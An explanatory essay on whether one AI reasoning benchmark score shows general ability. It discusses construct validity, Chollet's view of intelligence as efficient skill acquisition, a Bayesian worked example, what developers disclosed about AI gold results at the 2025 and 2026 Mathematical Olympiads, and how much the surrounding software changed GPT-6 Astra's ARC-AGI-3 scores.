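# Does an AI reasoning result on one benchmark show general ability?

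## What a benchmark score can show about general ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI researchers use to compare systems. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions, software bugs to repair or puzzles on a grid. Developers often announce a new system with a headline result, meaning a single score or medal on one such test. In 2025, for example, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes this as a first for AI.

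A high score on one reasoning benchmark may mean that the system reasons better in general. It may also mean that the developer prepared the system for that kind of test, much as a school can drill its pupils for one exam. Either could produce the same score, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

### Models, training and the software around them

The systems discussed here are built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict text, which can answer questions, write code and so on. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training in working through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. A prompt is the text a model receives, which contains the task and often some instructions. A hint is any part of the prompt that describes how to approach the tasks on the test.

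Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Every major general-purpose model now goes through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

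A model often runs inside a harness, which *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes as a program that manages the calls to the model and handles perception, memory and tools for it. A harness for mathematics might request twenty proofs, send each one back to the model for criticism and submit the best of those that pass. The resulting score measures the harness and the model together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes this point about testing "agents" (systems that act over many steps).

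### Three claims from one score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody observes the phenomenon. What a reader gets is a percentage of matching answers, and from a high percentage the reader might conclude any of the following:

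- The system does well on GSM8K.
- The system does well on school word problems, including problems that are not in GSM8K.
- The system does well on unfamiliar reasoning tasks in general.

Barring grading errors and luck, the score alone establishes the claim about GSM8K. Claims about word problems or about reasoning need further support, and broader claims need more of it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Measurement to Meaning*, using Olympiad problems as an example. They think it reasonable to infer from high Olympiad accuracy that a system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. (Even that is generous, since Olympiad contestants don't need linear algebra.) They think it much less reasonable to infer expert-level mathematical reasoning, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and monitoring one's own thinking, and Olympiad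 accuracy gives little information about these.

A claim about a type of task can be wrong even when nobody has gamed the benchmark. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on them is a poor guide to performance on the same kind of problem with large, awkward numbers.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain future date and blue if not. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Success on a legal benchmark likewise fits "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied" and "recognising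 patterns in questions from familiar sources". More questions of the same kind may not show which description is right. For example, a thousand extra word problems would make a GSM8K score more precise but would not show whether it reflects general reasoning ability.

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score is evidence about the phenomenon the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

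### Where engineering enters

Task-specific engineering is any choice of data, prompt, software or method that a developer makes to raise the score on one test or type of test. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, distinguishes two degrees of it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). "Task-specific overfitting" means preparing a system with knowledge of the very tasks on which it will be scored. "Domain-specific overfitting" means preparing it for tasks of that general kind, for instance by training it on large numbers of synthetic lookalikes. A system that has already seen the actual questions may fail on new ones of the same type, so its score is weak evidence even that it is good at that type of task. If it has only practised on lookalikes, it may be excellent at the whole type, and only the claim about reasoning in general is in doubt.

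The most obvious way a model can be prepared for a benchmark is through its training data. Public benchmarks are on the web, so their questions, answers or close copies can end up in the training data without anyone intending it, which researchers call contamination. A developer can also add a curated corpus, meaning a hand-picked collection of examples or worked solutions. A general-purpose model is trained for many kinds of task and tested without being changed for the test, but someone still chose its training data. A model that takes a mathematics contest unchanged may have had a good part of its training on contest mathematics. The second International AI Safety Report, as excerpted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of improvement to techniques applied after a model's initial training, including "refining models for specific tasks".

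Prompts vary in how specific they are to a test. "Explain your steps" suits nearly any test, "look for an invariant, then try induction" suits a much smaller set of problems, and a prompt that contains solved examples of the same kind is more specific still. Some instruction is harmless or even desirable. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a particular output format. Such a requirement can cause errors that have nothing to do with reasoning, and a sentence explaining the format helps prevent them.

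A harness, the software around a model, may only pass the task to the model and return the answer, or it may also contain strategies written by people who have studied the test. The boundary between harness and model changes over time. The ARC Prize Foundation traces the reasoning model back to chain-of-thought prompting, a technique for getting a model to write out intermediate steps, which began as an addition that researchers outside OpenAI built around GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the idea in-house and sold it as part of a general-purpose model, o1.

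Letting a model reason for longer can help on many kinds of problem, so using a lot of computation does not in itself fit a system to a test. The amount still affects what the score means, because if a developer spends a hundred times as much on each test question as any customer would, the result comes from a system that nobody uses.

A score can also depend on choosing among many attempts. Anthropic describes a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Whether that figure is useful depends on how the final answer is chosen. Taking the most common answer works on any task with short answers. A grader built to judge Olympiad proofs is another piece of task-specific engineering, and a human who picks the correct attempt by looking at the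 answer key has done part of the test for the model.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that any two scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare because set-up and access vary so much, and that the harness has a huge effect on tests of agents. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which covers that work, notes that developers rarely disclose many of these details.

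Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that benchmark performance is not a reliable indicator of general ability. He invokes Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and compares benchmarks with IQ tests. People who are coached on parts of an IQ test score higher on those parts, but the test then predicts their performance on other tasks less well. Developers can adapt a model to a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can adapt a person. The analogy is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Fodor's, because a test that predicts less well can still predict something. Salaudeen and colleagues cite research in which training methods that raised scores across several benchmarks also tended to help on a new, real-world task. Fodor's evidence about particular models is also old by now.

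### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

The most influential argument against inferring general ability from a benchmark score predates reasoning models. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and later a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, argued that a system's skill at a task depends on its priors (what its developer built into it), its experience (how much practice it has had), and how well it turns both into competence at something new. He defines intelligence as only the last of these. A developer with enough knowledge or data can therefore give a system almost any level of skill at a task, even if the system has very little intelligence in this sense.

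A program's skill at a task can come from priors, as it did in chess. Researchers once expected that a program would need something like a general intellect to beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997 using fast search and chess knowledge from its engineers, and it was no use for anything else. Skill can also come from data. If a developer can generate unlimited examples of a task, a program can store them in a lookup table with their correct answers and, for each new case, return the answer to the closest stored example. The program may perform superbly, but it has learned nothing that it could apply to a second task.

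Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. His formal definition divides the difficulty of the generalisation a system achieves by the sum of its priors and experience, then averages the result over a range of tasks. Under this definition, two systems with equal scores can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a few examples and the other needed ten million.

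The standard precaution in machine learning is a held-out test, a set of tasks that developers keep out of the system's training data, or that someone else keeps from the developers. Such a test shows whether a system can handle cases it has not met, which Chollet calls system-centric generalisation. But the developer may still know what sort of case is coming and build for it. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. This definition treats the developer as part of the system, so the developer's foresight is not counted as the system's ability.

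Chollet describes degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete list of positions needs no generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, and most held-out tests measure only this. Broad generalisation covers a wide class of tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee. Extreme generalisation extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. A claim that a system does well on unfamiliar reasoning tasks in general is a claim of broad or extreme generalisation.

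Language models may still be able to generalise. The ARC Prize Foundation now holds that reasoning models can adapt to tasks some distance from their training, although it thinks they still depend on knowledge of the domain. The developer-aware standard is hard to apply in practice because when a model has trained on a large part of the web, outsiders cannot tell what its training included, and its developers may not know either. The Foundation therefore reports official scores only for systems without special preparation for its test, but it promises to discount direct targeting only "to the extent possible".

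### The objection that skill is what users want

One objection to judging a system by how it acquired its skill is that users need only the results. A company that needs its invoices checked cares whether they are checked correctly, not whether the software learned from ten examples or ten million. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), also focuses on performance: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that a 2023 analysis of nine definitions of AGI similarly concluded that performance and capabilities matter and the processes behind them do not. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a conceptual objection, granting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence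 but doubting that the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to it.

Chollet concedes much of this. He accepts skill at a task as the right measure when the task itself is the goal. On its website, the ARC Prize Foundation calls automating valuable work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. In its 2026 paper, the Foundation accepts that better harnesses have economic value even when they don't indicate progress towards AGI.

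The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks engineered skill is fake, but it gives much less support to inferring general ability from one benchmark. Hardly any user needs GSM8K solved. Users want to know whether the skill will carry over to their own tasks, which differ from the test in ways nobody has listed. Researchers call this transfer, meaning improvement on tasks other than those the system was trained or adjusted for. Definitions of AGI in terms of skill also ask for many skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility as well as the proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores a system on a list of separate abilities. Another proposal, also quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, separates capability, which is how difficult a task an agent can manage, from generality, which is how its successes spread over different tasks. An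 Olympiad medal is impressive evidence of capability in one field but almost no evidence of generality, whichever side of the argument one takes.

### How far one score should move a reader

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new system has made a large gain on a well-known reasoning benchmark. The gain is either general (the system reasons better on unfamiliar tasks) or narrow (its makers fitted it to this type of test). Before seeing the score, a reader thinks the two equally likely, so the odds are 1:1. Suppose also that a score this high has probability 0.8 if the gain is general and 0.6 if it is narrow. The second figure is large because fitting a system to a type of test is meant to produce high scores.

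By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of those probabilities. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, so even odds become 4:3 in favour of a general gain, which raises its probability only from 50% to about 57%.

Now suppose someone gives the same system an unannounced test in another field. A good result has probability 0.7 if the gain is general but only 0.1 if it is narrow, since nobody could prepare for the test. The ratio is 7, so a good result raises the odds that the gain is general from 4:3 to 28:3, or about 9:1. A bad result has probability 0.3 if the gain is general and 0.9 if it is narrow, so it would lower the odds to 4:9, making a narrow gain more likely.

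The second test is much stronger evidence because a narrow system would probably fail it; its difficulty matters little. The original benchmark could have been just as informative. If nobody had prepared for it, and a narrow system's probability of reaching the same score had been 0.1 instead of 0.6, the score alone would have moved the odds to 8:1.

The multiplication is valid only if the two results are independent given each hypothesis. If the gain is narrow, for example, the probability of passing the second test must be the same whatever the first score was. This condition can easily fail, because the developer may have trained on both fields or both tests may use the same question format. If a narrow system with a high first score would pass the second test with probability 0.5, the second ratio falls from 7 to 1.4, and the final odds are just under 2:1.

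## What developers disclosed about the Mathematical Olympiad results

Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own account of how it prepared a system for a test. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a good case for judging how useful such accounts are. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same six problems within two days of each other, but they described their preparation differently.

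IMO contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. They have to write proofs, which graders score out of seven, for a maximum of 42 points. The organisers set new problems every year, so a model tested right after the contest cannot have trained on those problems, though it may well have trained on decades of older ones.

### The specialised systems of 2024

In 2024 Google DeepMind combined two systems it had built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and then translate the proofs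 back. DeepMind reported at the time that the systems needed minutes for one problem and up to three days for the others, as quoted by the blogger Willison in a post of the same title.

DeepMind disclosed how specialised this result was. It had built the systems for mathematics, people had rewritten the exam for them, and the systems ran far past the time limit.

### Two language models with 35 points each

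Both 2025 systems were language models that read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in prose and mathematical notation, without tools and within the contest's time limits. Each solved problems 1 to 5 and got nothing for problem 6, for a total of 35 points, the cutoff for gold. The scientist and author Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis report in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025) that 72 of the 630 human contestants won gold that year, 45 of them with the same 35 points.

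OpenAI's researchers gave their account in social-media posts, which Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, collected. They added to it in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. DeepMind's account is the blog post by Luong and Lockhart, who coordinated the project. The two accounts differ most on training and on the help that the model received:

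| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased experimental reasoning model | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, with a public release to follow |
| Training | "General-purpose" reinforcement learning | Extra reinforcement learning that used reasoning and theorem-proving data |
| Hints and worked solutions | No IMO-specific context, according to one researcher | General hints for IMO problems and access to a corpus of solutions |
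| Computation | Hours of reasoning, partly in parallel; no figures | Parallel reasoning within the time limit; no figures |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists whom OpenAI hired | IMO coordinators |

Luong and Lockhart of DeepMind write that they gave Gemini access to "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems". The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* describes these as solutions "from previous IMO tasks", which would be much closer to practising on past papers. Luong and Lockhart did not say this, and past IMO problems may have made up most of the corpus or none of it. They also did not explain what "access" meant. The model might have trained on the solutions, received them in its prompt or looked them up during the test.

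Google DeepMind said it added "some general hints and tips on how to approach IMO problems" to Gemini's instructions. It did not publish the hints, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they fitted contest problems.

The extra training probably deserves more attention than the hints, because it changed the model itself and not just the prompt. Luong and Lockhart write that they trained this version of Gemini further with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. They also thank fifty named experts for "providing data and evaluations". The credits in another version of the announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold medal standard* (2025), list separate leaders for training data, for running Deep Think and for "an enhanced inference approach" (inference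 means running a trained model). Evidently the system that took the IMO required a good deal of work beyond the ordinary Deep Think mode, in which Gemini explores several solutions at once and combines them before it answers.

### What OpenAI meant by "not IMO-specific"

Noam Brown, one of the three researchers on OpenAI's core team, wrote that "this isn't an IMO-specific model" and called it a reasoning model with new experimental general-purpose techniques. His colleague Alexander Wei wrote that the team had succeeded "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* quotes a statement from OpenAI that "This wasn’t a system built for math."

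In the Sequoia interview, the team said Wei had been working on a reinforcement learning technique for tasks where checking an answer is hard, such as writing a proof several pages long. The ideas began to come together about six months before the interview, and the team spent a final couple of months preparing the model for the IMO. The team also had the model use more computation in parallel, with what Brown called a multi-agent component, though he would not describe the exact techniques. Sheryl Hsu, the third member, said nothing in the system was "very bespoke to IMO".

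Most of these statements describe methods, and a general method can produce a narrow system. Reinforcement learning is very general, for example, but a developer could use it to train a model only on olympiad proofs. Brown also wrote, in a separate post, that the work had involved collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematics data, which would go into future models too. OpenAI therefore had its own curated corpus, and the two systems differed less than the announcements suggested. The main difference may have been whether the developer also put contest-specific help into the prompt.

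OpenAI published the model's proofs, so anyone can check the mathematics but not the training. The remaining support for Brown's statement is mostly testimony. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped to train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a ten-hour programming contest. Wei said that the IMO model did even better on problems from the Putnam, a North American contest for university students, but gave no scores. Brown's one example from outside contests was a problem a Stanford mathematician had sent him repeatedly for about a year. The new model could not solve it either, but it recognised that it had failed.

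### Ramasesh's reply, and what the graders certified

Vinay Ramasesh, who had worked on the project, responded to suspicion about DeepMind's hints and corpus. According to The Decoder, he stated that a Deep Think system without IMO material or IMO instructions could also win gold, with the same score. This describes an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one ingredient of a system and measure how the score changes. If Ramasesh is right, neither the hints nor the corpus was necessary for the 35 points.

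Ramasesh's statement is more useful than Brown's because it concerns a specific comparison that someone could check. But DeepMind did not release the proofs from this second run, name the graders or disclose the number of attempts. Ramasesh also did not say, in The Decoder's report, that the second system lacked the additional reinforcement learning. Even a fully documented version of his experiment might therefore rule out the prompt as the explanation without testing the effect of the training.

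The score is also too coarse to show whether the hints had a moderate effect. These systems could solve five of the 2025 problems, but the sixth was far too hard for them, so systems of quite different strength could all have scored 35. The hints might have greatly reduced the computation needed, or made the proofs more reliable, without raising the score.

DeepMind documented its grading better than OpenAI did. IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they used for students. Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's project, complained that outsiders could not award a medal without the official marking guideline, which the organisers do not publish. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* quotes his comment that losing one point would have meant silver. Maginative interprets this as a report that OpenAI did lose a point, but his post does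 not show that any grader deducted one. OpenAI's three graders worked independently and agreed on every proof.

The IMO certified five proofs but did not assess whether the model that wrote them could do anything else. Luong and Lockhart write that the organisers' review "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model". Marcus and Davis report that the mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported competition result whose methodology the developer had not disclosed in advance.

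### Gold in programming contests

OpenAI's best public evidence of general ability came from programming. In 2025 its system also reached a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, and finished behind only five of the 330 human participants. It had the same five-hour time limit and 50-submission limit as they did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025), OpenAI entered an ensemble of general-purpose models and trained none of them specially for the contest. Brown said the best-performing model in the ensemble was the one that had won gold at the IMO.

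In September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, while the best human team solved 11. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), said that GPT-5 answered 11 correctly and an experimental reasoning model solved the last one on the ninth submission. The experimental model also chose which solutions to submit. Both models could run code but had no internet access. Rohaninejad did not say in that statement whether the experimental model was the one from the IMO, so only the informatics result can be tied to the IMO model with any confidence. Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 of the 12 problems.

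The informatics result establishes breadth across two kinds of contest, both of which have short, precisely stated problems and clear standards for a correct solution. It also counts against the narrowest reading of the IMO score, because a model fitted only to olympiad proofs would probably not have been the strongest member of a programming ensemble. It does not establish transfer from mathematics to programming, since OpenAI's general-purpose models train on both. To show transfer, OpenAI would have had to compare the model's programming before and after the mathematics work, and it published no such comparison. An ensemble's score also doesn't isolate any one member's contribution.

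### Two sceptical readings

Marcus and Davis called the IMO results "awfully impressive", but noted that neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier language models. Without an explanation, they saw little reason to assume that the unknown techniques would work on other kinds of problems. They also wanted to know whether the systems had become worse at other tasks, whether they could handle science or other kinds of mathematics, and how much each problem had cost to solve. Only the developers could answer these questions at the time.

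The argument from style is weaker. Deep Think's proofs read like a textbook, while OpenAI's read more like a nervous speaker reassuring themselves, and its model produced over 300 lines of algebra for a geometry problem. Marcus and Davis took this as a strong sign that OpenAI's model was "not simply a standard LLM", and so doubted that it was as versatile as one. Wei attributed the style to a small team not putting much effort into readability. The proofs would look much the same whether or not the model had lost abilities elsewhere.

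The research group Epoch AI argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the difficulty of the problems gave the new systems almost no chance to show a new ability. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates IMO problems on a difficulty scale where 50 is "brutal". He rated the five problems that both systems solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and problem 6 at 50. An IMO normally has two hard problems, and only one other contest since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower. In May, Google had announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad. AlphaProof, the specialised system of 2024, had solved one rated 40, so the 2025 contest could not show whether language models had caught up with it.

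*MathArena* (2025) reports that publicly available models scored below 40% on the same IMO. The best of them, however, sometimes solved the problem rated 25 for difficulty when it could choose among many attempts. Two independent researchers soon got five solutions from the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro with elaborate prompting, though in two cases they gave it hints about the specific problem. Epoch AI concludes that Deep Think was "simply realizing this latent potential".

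Problem 1, the easiest for humans, fits less well. Both experimental systems solved it, but no publicly available model in MathArena's test did. The experimental systems needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence, and Epoch AI suspects this is because they had nothing like human spatial intuition. It guesses that they needed more thinking time to work around this. If so, the ability would still be elicited rather than new.

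Epoch AI credits the systems with a real advance in reliability. With one submission per problem, they produced five proofs without a logical gap, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had averaged about 13 points in MathArena's test. Reliability on work that computers cannot easily check would be valuable well beyond mathematics. But the results do not show how the developers brought out the models' existing potential. They may have taught the models to check any long argument carefully, or to write olympiad proofs that satisfy olympiad graders, and five problems of easy to medium difficulty are not enough to tell which.

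### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai in July, with a gold cutoff of 29 points. Seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42. Several AI systems also scored 42, and the amount of documentation for their results varied widely.

The most informative account is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model. Anthropic told the model to write a rigorous, self-contained proof for each problem and gave it no tools or agent harness. The model produced four independent solutions per problem. Another model wrote a grading rubric for each problem, and Anthropic checked the rubrics against public reference solutions. Three models then graded each proof separately, and a proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it. Two of the three were Anthropic's own models, which is an obvious weakness, so human experts also graded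 the first solution to each problem. Anthropic had decided in advance that they would grade the first one.

All 24 solutions passed the panel, and the experts gave full marks to the six they saw. Nobody selected the best proof from several attempts, though one solution needed a second try at a lower effort setting because an attempt had run out of space. This is much better evidence of reliability than one good run. If the model had a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, the chance of 24 successes would be 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. Attempts at the same problem are not independent, so this calculation somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence.

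Anthropic gives May 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, two months before the contest, so the problems were not in its training data. The system card lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training sources, but does not state how much of this data was olympiad mathematics. DeepMind disclosed more on this point in 2025 than Anthropic did a year later.

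Two Chinese companies also announced perfect scores, Huawei with its system Celia and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) with dots-note-3.0. Xiaohongshu said it submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading, the news agency AFP reported. Technology companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, had to submit within a set time and could not intervene during the test. Xiaohongshu's model was still in beta. It was the lightest of a family of three, and the company planned to release it openly, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Huawei spoke of "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" across several fields of mathematics. Neither report covers the training data or hints, so these results have the same strengths and gaps as DeepMind's official gold, but without its partial disclosure.

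By this point, outsiders could also run the test. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that each scored 42 points. AFP, which covered his test, did not say how he graded the proofs.

*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports a test by Cline, which makes a coding agent. Cline ran eight available models in its own harness and gave each the problem and a single instruction to submit its strongest complete solution. Two AI graders scored the proofs without seeing which model wrote them, and a third resolved disagreements. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had a perfect score in Das's test, scored only 35, even though Cline ran several attempts and kept the best score on each problem.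 Kimi K3's scores on the same six problems thus differed by seven points, the value of a full problem, between the two informal tests.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller model with openly available weights, scored 30 in Cline's test, and its best run cost about 12 cents. The score is one point above the gold cutoff, a margin that could easily result from taking the best of several attempts. Cline also says that DeepSeek did not train the model specifically for olympiad problems. Cline cannot know this because it did not build the model, but it can confirm that it used the model as anyone else would.

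### What the repeat results say about 2025

By 2026 a language model could evidently reach gold without IMO hints, access to a library of solutions or a special contest version. Opus 5 had neither the hints nor the library, and it is the same model that Anthropic sells for programming and office work. This makes Ramasesh's statement easier to believe. It also fits Brown's prediction in the Sequoia interview that OpenAI would build the techniques behind its experimental model into its general ones, although we can't tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's score which techniques produced it.

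The 2026 results do not confirm either man's account of the 2025 systems. The later models had another year of development, several came from other companies, and they faced different problems. The 2026 results would look the same whether OpenAI's experimental model was as general as Brown said or was a specialist that competitors later matched with more general methods.

A model released to the public may still have been trained specifically for olympiad problems. After July 2025, every developer knew that a gold medal was within reach and would make headlines, and training on more olympiad proofs was an obvious way to get one. Brown had already written that OpenAI's mathematics data would go into its future models. Data that counts as special preparation one year can be part of the ordinary training mix the next, and the developer then has no special preparation to disclose.

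According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 5 averaged 90.8% without tools on the June 2026 edition of ArXivMath, a set of 49 questions drawn from new mathematics research papers. Training only on Olympiad problems would prepare a model poorly for these questions. But they are still mathematics questions with checkable final answers, and a developer who wanted a model to be good at mathematics would have trained it on many questions of that kind too.

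## Tests of the same model with different prompts and software

Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind could run their 2025 Olympiad systems, so nobody else could check how much the hints or extra software had contributed. When a model is publicly available, anyone can test this by giving it the same tasks twice, changing only the prompt or the software around it, and comparing the scores. Because the model itself stays the same, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

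Comparing two runs of the same model with different prompts or software cannot detect whether the model was trained specifically for the test. If a developer had trained it on ten thousand imitations of the test, that training would help in both runs, so the difference between their scores would not reveal it.

### Games without instructions

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It consists of 135 small turn-based games, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. On each turn the player receives a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. The player isn't told what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win, and has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan a route to the goal. The foundation kept language and outside knowledge out of the games so that a player could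 not succeed by having read a lot.

Anyone can play 25 of the games on the web. The verified scores of leading models come from a semi-private set. The Foundation does not publish the games in this set, but AI companies' servers necessarily receive them during a test.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The Foundation set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Thinking between moves costs money but doesn't lower the score.

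A typical person scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The baseline is demanding because it includes only people who finished the level. When the Foundation states that humans can solve all of the games, it means that people have solved each one, not that an ordinary person would solve them all.

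### What each harness sends to the model

A language model keeps no memory of its own between requests. During a long game, the harness sends it many requests, and the model has only the text and stored data that come with each one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that the Foundation uses, which differ in what they include with each request.

With the Standard harness, the model receives the state of the game and any notes it has kept. It reasons about the position, picks an action and can update its notes. The harness carries out the action and sends the model the new state and its notes, but not its earlier reasoning. If the model worked out on turn 12 that the blue square is a key and did not write this down, it has to work it out again.

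The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation grows too long, the software condenses it, a step called compaction, and the game continues from the condensed version. The model can therefore build on its earlier reasoning without having to choose what to write down every turn.

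### GPT-6 Astra's twelve scores

The Foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in September 2026. It used both harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
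| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Most reports of the result compare 62.7% with 99.9%, the best score in each harness condition. The first score comes from maximum effort and the second from high effort, so both the effort setting and the harness differ. The effect of the harness remains when effort is held constant. The scores are 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort, a gap of 35.9 points, and 54.8% and 99.9% at high effort, a gap of 45.1 points. The commonly reported gap of 37.2 points is slightly too large for maximum effort and too small for every other setting.

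The Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level. At maximum effort, the Standard run cost $26,098 and the adapter run cost $17,332. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process). A model uses more tokens when it has to work out its earlier conclusions again.

Under the Standard harness, more reasoning effort mostly raised scores, but the model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this exception, and it is a reason to be careful with any single score in the table. Under the adapter, effort made almost no difference, though scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for improvement.

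In the bottom row, with effort set to none, the adapter still added 61.5 points, even though there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from keeping the record of the game. This is a guess, because the Foundation's table does not separate the two features.

### Why 99.9% does not belong beside 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9% and does not mention the 62.7% in its summary of results. The 99.9% figure soon circulated next to the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model two months earlier. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model had used the Standard harness, which makes the comparison faulty. TNW had earlier published the same comparison.

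The like-for-like comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, both at maximum effort, which is still an eightfold increase. This comparison is valid only if the Foundation left its Standard harness essentially unchanged over the summer. That is uncertain, because in July OpenAI described the official software as keeping a record of past moves that loses its oldest entries, which is not obviously the same as a set of notes chosen by the model.

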